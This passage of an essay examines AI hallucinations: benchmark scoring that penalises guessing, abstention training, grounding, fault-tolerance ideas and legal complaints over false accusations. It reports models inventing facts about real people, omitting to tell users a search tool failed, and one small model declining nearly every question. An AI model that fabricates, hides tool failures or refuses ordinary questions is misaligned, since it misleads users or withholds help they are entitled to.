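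Kalai and colleagues want scoring that discourages guessing in the main rankings as well as in specialist tests, and at least one general index now partly does this. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company's overall index draws 10% of its weight from accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% from how often a model that fails to answer correctly avoids giving a wrong answer. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guessed instead of declining to answer, its accuracy would rise by 10 percentage points, adding 1 point to its index score, but its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, would rise from 0% to 100%, subtracting 5 points. Guessing would therefore lower its score on that part of the index, though another 10% of the weight goes to a version of *Humanity's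 Last Exam* that counts only right answers.

### Training models to decline

Developers can use the same arithmetic in training. In reinforcement learning, a model answers questions, a grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and "I don't know" scores 0, then declining scores higher on average than answering when the model would be right less than three times in four. This method requires a large stock of questions with known answers, and the habit of declining has to carry over to questions outside that stock.

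Results from two successive Google models suggest that a model can make far fewer errors without knowing more. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, got a little over half of the AA-Omniscience questions right. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time, according to *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, which works out to about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis measured 55% accuracy for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it had learned few new answers, if any. Yet its net score of 33 on Artificial Analysis' scale means that it gave only about 22 wrong answers per 100. Google did not disclose how it trained Gemini 3 Pro, so outsiders can't tell why the errors nearly halved.

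*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes reducing hallucinations as a core training objective for that model. Anthropic's idea of honesty includes not guessing when confidence is low, and Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty. These are the developer's own tests, and they don't separate the effect of the training from the effect of a more capable model.

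Training of this kind can make a model decline too often. On an earlier edition of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A model of that size cannot store many obscure facts. Its rate was low because it declined to answer, and a user with a hard question would have learned almost nothing from it.

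### The "known entity" signal

A model can learn to decline at the right moments only if something inside it tracks what it has learned. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers found it by tracing the model's features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, while it answered questions about people.

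This model declines to answer by default. One group of features pushes it towards replying that it can't answer, and they stay active unless something suppresses them. The name of someone who appears often in the training text, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which switch off the default and allow the model to answer. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin left the default in place, and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model replied quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

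The same thing can happen without any interference. Because the known-entity features respond to the person rather than to the fact in question, they may switch off the default when the model recognises a name but has not learned that fact. The model then gives a plausible answer. This would explain why a chatbot might invent a birthday for a moderately well-known researcher but decline to give one for a complete stranger.

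This is encouraging for the prevention view because it identifies a specific fault that training might repair, by making the signal depend on the fact as well as the name. However, the evidence is narrow. It comes from one small model that is now well out of date, and the researchers say their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts.

### Adding knowledge

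Developers can also reduce errors by giving a model more knowledge. Even if the model is no more cautious than before, it will lack the right answer less often, so it will make fewer wrong guesses. A model that guesses wrongly in half of the cases where it lacks the answer makes 25 errors per 100 questions if its accuracy is 50%, but only 10 if its accuracy is 80%.

Larger models store more facts. But The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in the first AA-Omniscience results, accuracy rose with model size while the hallucination rate did not track size. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had a better net score than larger versions of the Chinese model Kimi K2 because it guessed less. Developers evidently have to work on knowledge and caution separately.

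Making a model larger cannot supply facts that are missing from its training text. The model has to look those facts up or decline to answer.

### Grounding answers in documents

With grounding, a system can search the web or a private collection to answer questions that pretraining cannot cover, such as those about yesterday's news or a company's own files.

*HalluHard* (2026) tested models in harder conditions than a single short question. It asked them 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, continued each conversation over several turns, and required them to cite sources for factual statements. A separate system then retrieved the sources to check whether they supported those statements. Web search helped, but the best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 with search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Models often cited real documents that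 did not support their statements.

The figure is for models from late 2025, and later ones have probably improved. The type of error matters more than the exact rate, because it can occur even when retrieval succeeds. A model can misstate the contents of the right document, or accurately repeat a document that is about someone else, as in MacIsaac's case. Tools sold to lawyers, which search collections of real cases, have made both kinds of error.

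A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP" in a software setting. A model that hasn't learned that the letters stand for Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting AI systems to other software, may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and summarise whatever it finds.

A search tool can fail altogether. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model receives a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts how often the final reply fails to mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Readers have more reason to trust an answer if they believe the model has checked the web, so an undisclosed search failure may do more harm than an ordinary answer from memory. The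 large drop between successive models suggests that training can greatly reduce this fault.

### Error rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 difficult questions from business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. All but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of about 5. The version introduced in October 2026 has 3,000 questions, and models answer them without web search or other tools. The company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so comparing scores across the two versions understates how much models have improved.

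According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 led in November 2026 with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, so Fable gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and left about 9 unanswered or only partly answered. By the company's definition, its hallucination rate was therefore about 57% (12 out of 21). Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

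Those two percentages misleadingly make Fable look about fourteen times as unreliable. The Gemini models' 4% is a share of the questions they failed to get right, so it amounts to at most 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, and fewer if they got many right. The ranking also limits how accurate they could have been. The third-highest net score was 64, and neither Gemini model was in the top three. A model with a 4% hallucination rate needs to get about 65 questions in 100 right to score 64, so their accuracy can't have been much higher than that.

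| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Unanswered or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | at most about 65 | between about 1 and 4 | at least about 33 |

Fable gave at least 14 more right answers per 100 questions than the Gemini models, and at least 8 more wrong ones. Which is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Suppose one of the Gemini models got 60 right, which would mean between 1 and 2 wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Fable scores 67 and the Gemini model about 58. With a penalty of 3, Fable scores 79 − 36 = 43 and the Gemini model about 55, and with a penalty of 9, Fable's score is negative. Fable might well abstain more often if the question stated the penalty, which is the kind of flexibility that open rubrics are meant to test.

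Neither set of figures measures a chatbot's error rate in daily use, because the questions are hard by design, most people ask easier ones, and many chatbots can search. If developers trained their models on the questions that Artificial Analysis has made public, it doesn't seem to have distorted the results. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average.

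The main finding for the dispute over prevention is that both kinds of progress are real. On a test with its easiest questions removed, the best models went in a year from being wrong about as often as right to being right more than six times as often as wrong. Other models have reduced wrong answers to a few per 100 questions by declining to answer a large share of them. No model in these results combines Fable's knowledge with Gemini's tendency to decline rather than answer wrongly.

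### OpenAI's changing figure for GPT-6 Astra

Developers' own figures need more caution than those from Artificial Analysis. The results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of 3 September 2026, lists 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page and found that a few hours after the first copies, Astra's figure had changed from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. Both had returned to their original values by the following evening.

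OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate. Astra did better than Sol in every version of the table, but its advantage went from about threefold to nearly fivefold and back within about a day.

The benchmark probably measures how accurately models describe their own capabilities and tools, rather than how accurately they state facts about the world. OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do and what tools it has, which matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. The 4.2% therefore probably doesn't mean that 4 in 100 of Astra's factual answers were false.

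OpenAI tested factual errors separately by rerunning conversations in which users had flagged mistakes by its earlier models. It reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The company warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the error rates do not show how often the models err in ordinary use. The selection may also make a new model look more accurate than it is, because users flagged these conversations for older models' mistakes. A new model could do better on them while making different errors elsewhere.

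Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives hardly any detail about the internal benchmark, not even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can judge the revision. In a test of 100 items, the difference between 4.2% and 2% is about two answers and could easily be due to chance. In a test of 10,000 items, it is 220 answers, so something about the model or OpenAI's measurement must have changed.

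## The case for detecting, disclosing and correcting errors

Even the model that led Artificial Analysis' ranking in November 2026 gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 hard questions. Given results like this, people who favour managing errors expect some falsehoods to get past any preventive measure. They therefore judge a system by how soon someone finds an error, how openly the system signals uncertainty, and how easily people can correct the error.

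Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), who work for FlowX.AI, a company that builds AI systems for businesses, state the view most bluntly in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*. They think companies are wrong to wait for a model that never hallucinates, and that the system around the model should instead ensure that no hallucination reaches a user "unnoticed, unflagged, or uncorrected". That is a weaker promise than their title suggests, since a falsehood with a warning attached seems to satisfy it.

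### Judging a system by its repairs

Some computer scientists took the same position on crashes a generation ago. In 2002 Armando Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*, described a joint project at Stanford and Berkeley that treated hardware faults, software bugs and operators' mistakes as facts to cope with, since decades of work had not got rid of them. His argument uses a standard formula for availability (A), the share of the time that a system is working:

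A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

The share of time a server is available depends only on the ratio of its mean time to failure (MTTF) to its mean time to recovery (MTTR). A server with an MTTF of 1,000 hours and an MTTR of 10 hours is available 99.0% of the time. Doubling the MTTF or halving the MTTR raises this to 99.5%.

Fox gives practical reasons to work on recovery. Disk makers quoted 120 years between failures, a claim that most customers could never test, whereas anyone can time a recovery that takes hours. Short failures may also do less damage. In April 2002 most of eBay's services went down for 280 minutes. A six-minute outage every week would have added up to about as much downtime over a year, but would probably not have made the news.

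The point about measurement applies to hallucinations too. A developer would need an enormous test to show that a model errs once in a million answers, but can easily record how long each reported error takes to fix. The formula fits hallucinations less well. Everyone notices when a website is down, but a false sentence looks like a true one, so the recovery time has to include the time it takes someone to notice the error. An outage also ends when the service returns, whereas people who have read a false accusation may already have cancelled a concert because of it. Fox's colleagues were building an undo function for the operators of an email server, and few decisions outside a computer have one. Fast repair is therefore a good substitute for prevention only if someone finds the error before anyone acts on it, or if the action can be reversed.

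### Fault, error and failure

Engineers in dependable computing, which covers systems such as aircraft controls and cash machines, have a vocabulary for what happens between a defect and its consequences. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the three main terms in this vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | In MacIsaac's case |
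|---|---|---|
| Fault | The known or suspected cause of an error | Whatever led the system to attach articles about another man to his name |
| Error | A part of the system's state that may lead to a failure | The false sentence, before anyone received it |
| Failure | The event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service | The appearance of that sentence on someone's screen |

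A fault can lie dormant, as when a system confuses two men but does no harm until someone searches for one of them. An error can also disappear before it causes a failure, for instance because a check removes the false sentence. But if a failure occurs, it acts as a fault in any other system that relies on the first one. Avižienis and colleagues count organisations as parts of such systems, so Google's failure became a fault in the First Nation's decision about the concert.

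Avižienis and colleagues list four ways to interrupt this sequence. Fault prevention keeps faults out of a system, and fault removal finds and repairs those already there. Fault tolerance detects errors and recovers from them to avoid failures while faults are still present. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to do. They group prevention with removal as "fault avoidance", and tolerance with forecasting as "fault acceptance".

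That looks much like the dispute over hallucinations, except that these engineers don't ask anyone to choose one approach. People carry out all four activities imperfectly. Prevention misses some faults, repairs miss some and introduce others, and the mechanisms for tolerating faults have faults of their own. The engineers conclude that only a combination gives a dependable system, which they define as one that avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This definition fits the management view, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

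It is also relevant to the complaint that management leaves the source of an error in place. In this tradition, recovery includes dealing with the fault as well as the error, and engineers usually follow recovery with maintenance that removes the fault.

The effectiveness of fault tolerance depends on its coverage, the probability that it works when an error has occurred. One common technique is to run the same computation several times, or on several machines, and compare the results. Identical copies are enough when hardware parts break independently, or when a software fault shows up only occasionally. They don't help against a solid fault, which the same input triggers every time, because every copy fails in the same way. Engineers guard against solid faults by building separate versions with different designs.

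The double check that Kalai and colleagues tried compares identical copies of a model, so it misses mistakes that recur. Asking another company's model would be closer to using a different design, but two models trained on much the same web pages may well make the same mistakes.

### How scientists use models that hallucinate

In some sciences, researchers already get reliable results from models that hallucinate. The philosopher Charles Rathkopf explains how in *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025). He counts an output as a hallucination if it misrepresents its subject, nobody intended the distortion, and the distortion came from the model rather than from its training data or input.

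Rathkopf thinks such errors are unavoidable in any model that has to produce complex outputs unlike those in its training data. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible protein sequences of 100 amino acids, and no data set can establish what is true of them all. Researchers also can't trace a hallucination to a single number inside the model and fix it there. He concludes that researchers should assess the whole workflow, meaning the model and every step that screens its output or guides how scientists interpret it.

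His first case is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that interact with them. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape, and the model tends to hallucinate a compact one. DeepMind first tried to prevent these hallucinations by adding training examples from an older program, which draws such stretches as loose loops. This greatly reduced the hallucinations but didn't eliminate them.

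So the system also generates many candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking uses a part of the network that DeepMind trained to predict errors instead of structures. It also penalises candidates in which atoms from different chains overlap. To counteract the bias towards compact shapes, it favours candidates that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings. The top-ranked structure comes with a confidence score for the area around each atom, so a biologist can judge which regions to rely on.

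DeepMind tested both of these steps, detection and disclosure, on proteins or structures it had not used to train the model. The top-ranked candidate became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, and low confidence scores did identify the regions without a fixed shape. Such tests are necessary because confidence scores, like the model's other outputs, can be wrong.

Rathkopf's other case is SEEDS, a weather model that works without anyone finding its individual errors. It takes a few conventional forecasts and generates many more, typically 512, each a complete map of the world's weather on a future date. Any one map might be physically impossible, for example because a temperature doesn't fit the air pressure. There are too many possible inconsistencies to test for them all, and the developers acknowledge they can't rule such maps out.

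Forecasters can tolerate this because they use the whole collection, for example to estimate the chance of rain from the share of maps that show it. The developers correct that share for known biases and test the resulting probabilities against past weather. One impossible map in 512 barely changes the result, as long as such maps are not too common and don't tend to err in the same direction.

Rathkopf claims that hallucination is inevitable, but his conclusion requires only that present models hallucinate, which nobody disputes. It therefore follows even though the mathematical proofs allow for very low error rates. He also states a condition that limits the argument, which is that researchers can build a reliable workflow only where they already know a good deal about the subject, as protein chemists and meteorologists do.

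Many of the questions people ask chatbots lack that kind of background. General knowledge does not make 10 September a less plausible birthday than 11 September, so a checker has to look up the date. Someone who asks a question once and acts on the answer also does not benefit from errors averaging out over 512 attempts.

Office paperwork is a more promising case. Răduță and colleagues describe checks on invoice data that an ordinary program can run without a language model. The program searches the original document for the extracted amount, looks for a label such as "Total:" beside it, and checks that the individual items add up to it. These checks can catch an invented amount even when the model is confident, but they can't show that the supplier charged the right price.

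### One bank's scheme

In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), of the Canadian bank CIBC, argue that nobody can eliminate hallucinations. They therefore propose managing them through a repeating cycle of detection, mitigation, validation and refinement, which they apply to extracting information from loan applications, contracts and statements.

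Suppose, to adapt one of their examples, that a loan agreement takes effect on 15 March 2024 and the model extracts 1 January 2024. In the detection stage the system looks for signs that something is wrong. It can compare the date with the document, ask the model how confident it is, or put the question several times and measure how far the answers disagree. One measure of disagreement is semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning:

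H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If the model gives the same date five times, the entropy is 0. If it gives one date four times and another once, the entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50, which is a reason to check the answer more closely.

If the model gives 1 January all five times, the entropy is also 0. Pesaranghader and Li acknowledge this limitation and propose to address it by measuring the model's calibration on questions with known answers. But this can only show the bank that the model is overconfident in general. The system has to check the date against the agreement to detect that it is wrong.

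The next step is to mitigate the error in a way that suits its likely cause. For example, retraining a model to fix one outdated interest rate would be wasteful if the system could look up the current rate. The scheme sorts causes into three tiers.

| Likely cause | Typical sign | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Answers vary, or the model is unsure | Adjust its confidence scores, or keep only answers on which several attempts agree |
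| The context | The answer doesn't fit the description of the field | Rewrite the instructions, or condense a long document first |
| The data | The value doesn't match the bank's records | Supply verified documents, or train the model further on checked examples |

In the validation stage, the system runs the same checks on the new output. If it still fails, the system logs a residual error and passes the case to another tier or to a person. The refinement stage uses these records to match remedies to signs, and the bank can then change its prompts, settings or model.

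This partly answers the objection that managing errors ignores their source, since a recurring error can lead to better instructions or further training. It also shows that the two camps differ little in practice, because this scheme for managing errors includes two forms of prevention: supplying documents and training the model further.

There is little evidence that the scheme works. Pesaranghader and Li list fewer hallucinations and more accurate data among its benefits but give no measurements. Validation is also weak because it reuses the checks that detected the error. Errors that those checks miss never enter the cycle, and a corrected answer can pass a check and still be false. For example, another of their remedies is to make the model's choice of words less random. This will tend to make five answers agree, but they may agree on a wrong date, such as 1 January.

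### What prevention and detection achieve together

If the two strategies belong together, it matters how much each adds to the other. Suppose a system writes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A check with a recall of 80% catches 40 of them and misses 10. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also flags 95 of the 950 true claims. A reviewer who goes through everything it flags therefore examines 135 claims to find 40 errors, or 3.4 for each error caught. (This assumes a perfect reviewer, which real ones are not.)

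Now suppose that prevention halves the 50 errors by turning 25 of the false claims into true ones. If the check's recall stays at 80%, it catches 20 of the remaining errors and misses 5. That is fewer than prevention alone would leave (25) or the check alone would leave (10).

However, the reviewer has to examine more claims for each error caught, 5.9 on average, even though the total falls from about 135 to 118. The number of false alarms hardly changes, because nearly all the claims were true to begin with.

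However, prevention may change the check's recall. If prevention removes only errors that the check would have caught, the first draft has half as many errors, but the finished text still has the 10 that the check missed before. If prevention instead removes those 10 and 15 others, the check catches the rest and no errors remain.

| Per 1,000 claims | False claims | Caught | Missed | True claims flagged | Claims examined per error caught |
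|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 3.4 |
| Prevention halves the errors, recall unchanged | 25 | 20 | 5 | about 98 | 5.9 |
| Prevention removes only errors the check would catch | 25 | 15 | 10 | about 98 | 7.5 |
| Prevention removes all those the check would miss, and 15 others | 25 | 25 | 0 | about 98 | 4.9 |

The benefits of the two strategies therefore multiply only to the extent that they deal with different errors. The same is true of several checks in a row. Răduță and colleagues write that the share of errors escaping their system is the product of the shares that each layer misses. Two checks that each miss 5% of errors would then let through 0.25%. But if both miss the same errors, 5% still get through. They recognise this danger and so include checks that use no language model, but they don't measure how independent their layers are. Their case study uses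 an imaginary insurer and illustrative figures.

Software engineers faced this problem when they combined different ways of finding bugs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the effectiveness of a combination depends on how good each method is and how much the methods depend on one another. A mediocre check that finds errors the others miss can therefore be worth more than a better one that duplicates an existing check.

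Prevention and detection often seem to overlap in language models. Training a model to abstain works best on questions where its internal states reflect uncertainty, and checks for inconsistent answers pick up much the same uncertainty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes another kind of error, which models make with high internal confidence. According to the paper, even a model's internal states often lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. These high-confidence errors are likely to get past both measures.

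The double-check experiment on four models fits this explanation. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered, while the other three models left at most 7%. The check removed the smallest share of wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.5. Four models are too few to prove the point, and they differ in other ways. Still, a developer whose model already abstains when it is unsure will probably gain less from asking it again than from comparing its answer with an outside source, such as the loan agreement.

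## The objection that this leaves the error in place

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man from Trondheim in Norway, once asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reported that it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025), by the digital rights group noyb, the story correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. OpenAI later gave ChatGPT web search, and the accusation stopped appearing. Even so, noyb helped Holmen complain to Norway's data protection authority, partly because the false information might remain inside the model.

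Critics of managing errors make several claims, most of which come up in Holmen's case. Some are factual claims that evidence could settle, while others are about who should bear the burden.

### Whether the falsehood comes back

One claim is that the source of the error survives, so the same falsehood returns for the next user whose answers aren't checked. Holmen's complaint was the second of this kind that noyb filed. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) announced the first, which concerned a public figure's wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block the data on certain prompts. Such a block protects only people who use those prompts. The false accusation against MacIsaac similarly returned when someone added the name of a town.

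Web search is a broader fix because it covers every question about who somebody is. But noyb (2025) conceded in its complaint only that search might make a repeat of the error less likely. A company that builds its own product on the same model and leaves search off doesn't get that protection.

It is less clear what source of the error would remain. noyb writes that incorrect data may remain in the model's dataset, but the dataset may never have contained a false record about Holmen. OpenAI's researchers showed that models make errors even when their training text contains none. The source may be a tendency to complete sentences about unfamiliar people with something plausible, in which case deleting one accusation would not protect the next person.

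*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) goes further, calling hallucination intrinsic to the architecture, "not a patchable error", on the grounds that the same kind of prompt can get a right answer on one occasion and a wrong one on another. The same mechanism does produce both, but the ratio of right answers to wrong ones can change, and it has improved a great deal on Artificial Analysis' tests. Asking a question twice is also good at catching answers that flip between right and wrong.

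The best reply to this objection is that developers can use the errors they find to train the model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this in *Features as Rewards*, working at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. They had Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small open model from Google, write long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims and used web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated. The researchers then trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to predict those labels.

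When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as grading with Gemini.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors. Another 13 came from repairs that fixed flagged claims, and 35 came from inserting the repairs while the model was still writing the answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. A user who ran the trained model without the probes would therefore get about 10% fewer hallucinations. The probes and inserted repairs reduced hallucinations by about 30% without any training.

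For now, the critics are largely right about this system, since most of the benefit disappears without the check. But the 10% may understate what training can do, because the researchers rewarded good corrections rather than accurate first drafts. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more direct method, in which a detector that marks the exact words at fault supplies the training reward, but it reports no results for this method.

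Large developers keep the errors that users find. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that OpenAI tested the model on difficult conversations flagged for factual errors and counted 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than with GPT-5.3 Instant. This shows that OpenAI uses the errors it knows about to test its models, but not whether it also trains on them. A developer could find out whether such training prevents other errors by training a model on half of its reported errors, switching off every check, and seeing whether the other half also became rarer.

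### The errors that get past a check

Another claim is that the errors a check misses are the most convincing ones. This is probably true of any check that relies on the model's own uncertainty, because a model can assign a high probability to a fluent falsehood, as *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) points out.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 60 hesitant and 40 confident, and a check catches 80% of the hesitant errors but only 10% of the confident ones.

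| | Hesitant errors | Confident errors | Confident share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| After the check | 12 | 36 | 75% |

The remaining errors are worse on average, as the critics expect, but there are fewer of both kinds. The check does harm only if it makes readers much more trusting. If readers would have believed 40 of the original 100 errors, the check would leave them worse off only if they believed more than 40 of the remaining 48 (83%).

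Checks that use outside evidence avoid much of this problem. A program that searched for a record of Holmen's conviction would find none, however high a probability the model assigned to the story. The Goodfire probes are a mixed case, because the researchers trained them on labels from web search but the finished probes read only the model's internal activity.

Checking against outside evidence can also miss errors, since a careless check might have accepted the articles about the other MacIsaac as confirmation. How confidently a model states something can also differ from how convincing readers find it. The correct details about Holmen's family made the story more believable, whatever probability the model gave it. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to show readers both the errors a check caught and those it missed, and count how many of each the readers believed.

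### The work and the blame

OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" and that they should "check important information". Joakim Söderberg, a lawyer at noyb, objects that a company can't spread false information and then add a small disclaimer that it may not be true. The disclaimer leaves users to check the answers and puts some of the blame on them if they don't. It also does little for the person a false answer is about. Holmen happened to ask about himself, but if a neighbour had asked, the answer would have damaged Holmen's reputation despite the warning.

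Defenders of management can reply that a contract or a law can put these duties back on the maker. In its complaint, noyb tries to do this under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires personal data to be accurate. It asks the Norwegian authority to order changes to the model and consider a fine. A hospital or a law firm could similarly require its supplier to check every citation and pay for any that turn out to be false.

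This answers the question of who is to blame well, but it is weaker on who has to do the work, because somebody must notice the error before anyone can enforce such a duty. People who use a chatbot at home also can't negotiate a contract. The complainant wrote to OpenAI, and noyb says the company replied with a template answer.

Whether the maker or the user can check an answer with less effort is partly an empirical question. If 10,000 people receive the same false answer and each spends three minutes checking it, they spend 500 hours on something the maker could have done once. But many chatbot answers are unique, and a user may care about only one of twenty statements in an answer. The maker is probably better placed to check answers to common questions, and the user to check answers to unusual ones. Records of the time each spends checking would show how far this is true, but not who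 should bear the loss when neither checks.

### Correcting a falsehood after someone has relied on it

Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read the output and believe it. OpenAI's later changes don't reach anyone who had already read the story, and even people who receive a correction may go on believing the original.

This objection is strong against correction after release, but not against a check that runs before the reader sees anything. Such a check takes time, so a chatbot that displays words as it generates them has to hold them back until the check finishes, or the reader may see the falsehood first. A company could estimate how much harm happens too early for correction to help by recording when users received a false statement, when they acted on it and when the correction arrived.

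### Deming's case against relying on inspection

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised manufacturers on quality, also held that inspection comes too late, but in a different sense. Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts* quotes the third of his 14 points for managers, which begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality." Companies used to make their goods, sort out the defective ones, and then rework or scrap them. Deming objected that by then the quality, good or bad, is already in the product. Sorting may keep a bad part from the customer, but the factory has already paid to make it and will keep making more like it.

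Waste matters less with language models, because rewriting a false sentence takes far less work than rebuilding an engine. The point about tomorrow's parts still applies well, and noyb makes the same complaint about blocked prompts.

Deming's followers kept using inspection. The management writer John Hunter calls sorting out failed items before the customer sees them "a path to failure". But in *Inspection is too late*, he also says that inspection is useful for collecting data, which can show whether a process has gone wrong or an attempt to improve it has worked. From the 1980s, car makers also kept inspecting, but mainly to control the process and learn from it, according to Michel Baudin's *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (2012).

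Deming also allowed exceptions where nobody knew how to build quality in. Baudin mentions two, integrated circuits and a bank's calculations and paperwork, where Deming thought mistakes "inevitable but intolerable". *What's All This Quality Stuff, Anyhow?*, a chip engineer's article in Electronic Design, reports that even with good designs, only 80% to 93% of chips might pass their first test, and that engineers test those chips again after packaging them.

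Language models seem more like chips than cars, because nobody knows how to build a model that makes no errors. But automatic equipment can test a chip against its specification and give consistent results. A similar test is possible when a model reports the total on an invoice, and much harder when it answers an open question about a stranger's life.

Critics who follow Deming can add that good checks and disclaimers weaken the pressure to fix the cause, because a developer whose checks hide most errors receives fewer complaints. Deming's own rule for when inspection pays helps to show how this might happen. If p is the share of items that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one item and k₂ the cost of letting a defective one through, a company should inspect everything when

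p > k₁/k₂

and otherwise nothing. (The rule assumes a stable process, which a developer that keeps changing its model doesn't have.)

Suppose that checking a claim costs 1 cent and a false claim does $5 of damage. Checking then pays when more than 0.2% of claims are false. If a disclaimer shifts all but 10 cents of that damage to the user, checking pays for the developer only when more than 10% of claims are false. The disclaimer weakens the developer's incentive to spend on prevention in the same way. On this reasoning, a disclaimer that shifts the cost is much more dangerous than a good check, and making the developer pay for errors would restore the pressure to prevent them even if the checks stayed.

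There is little direct evidence either way. OpenAI blames scoreboards that reward lucky guesses, and those would weaken the pressure even if nobody checked anything. On AA-Omniscience, models improved greatly in a year at answering without search or other tools, even though many products already had search to fall back on. This counts somewhat against the critics, but models might have improved faster if products had not had search. Developers could help settle this by publishing error rates with their checks switched on and off. If the error rate with checks off stopped falling once a developer had good checks, but kept falling for other developers, that would be evidence for the critics' view.

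### "ChatGPT is bullshit"

In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, of the University of Glasgow, instead locate the fault in ChatGPT's lack of concern for the truth. They use "bullshit" as Harry Frankfurt did, for speech that shows no such concern. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only this indifference, from hard bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, its design suggests that it intends to produce convincing text. Their case for hard bullshit is more tentative because it depends on disputed views about whether a program can intend anything.

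"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that a model is bullshitting even when its answer is true. If that is right, a check that removes every false sentence does not fix the fault. The paper also objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model misperceives the world and needs better inputs. It argues that connecting a model to a database will disappoint, because the model writes its queries and reads the results in the same way as it generates everything else.

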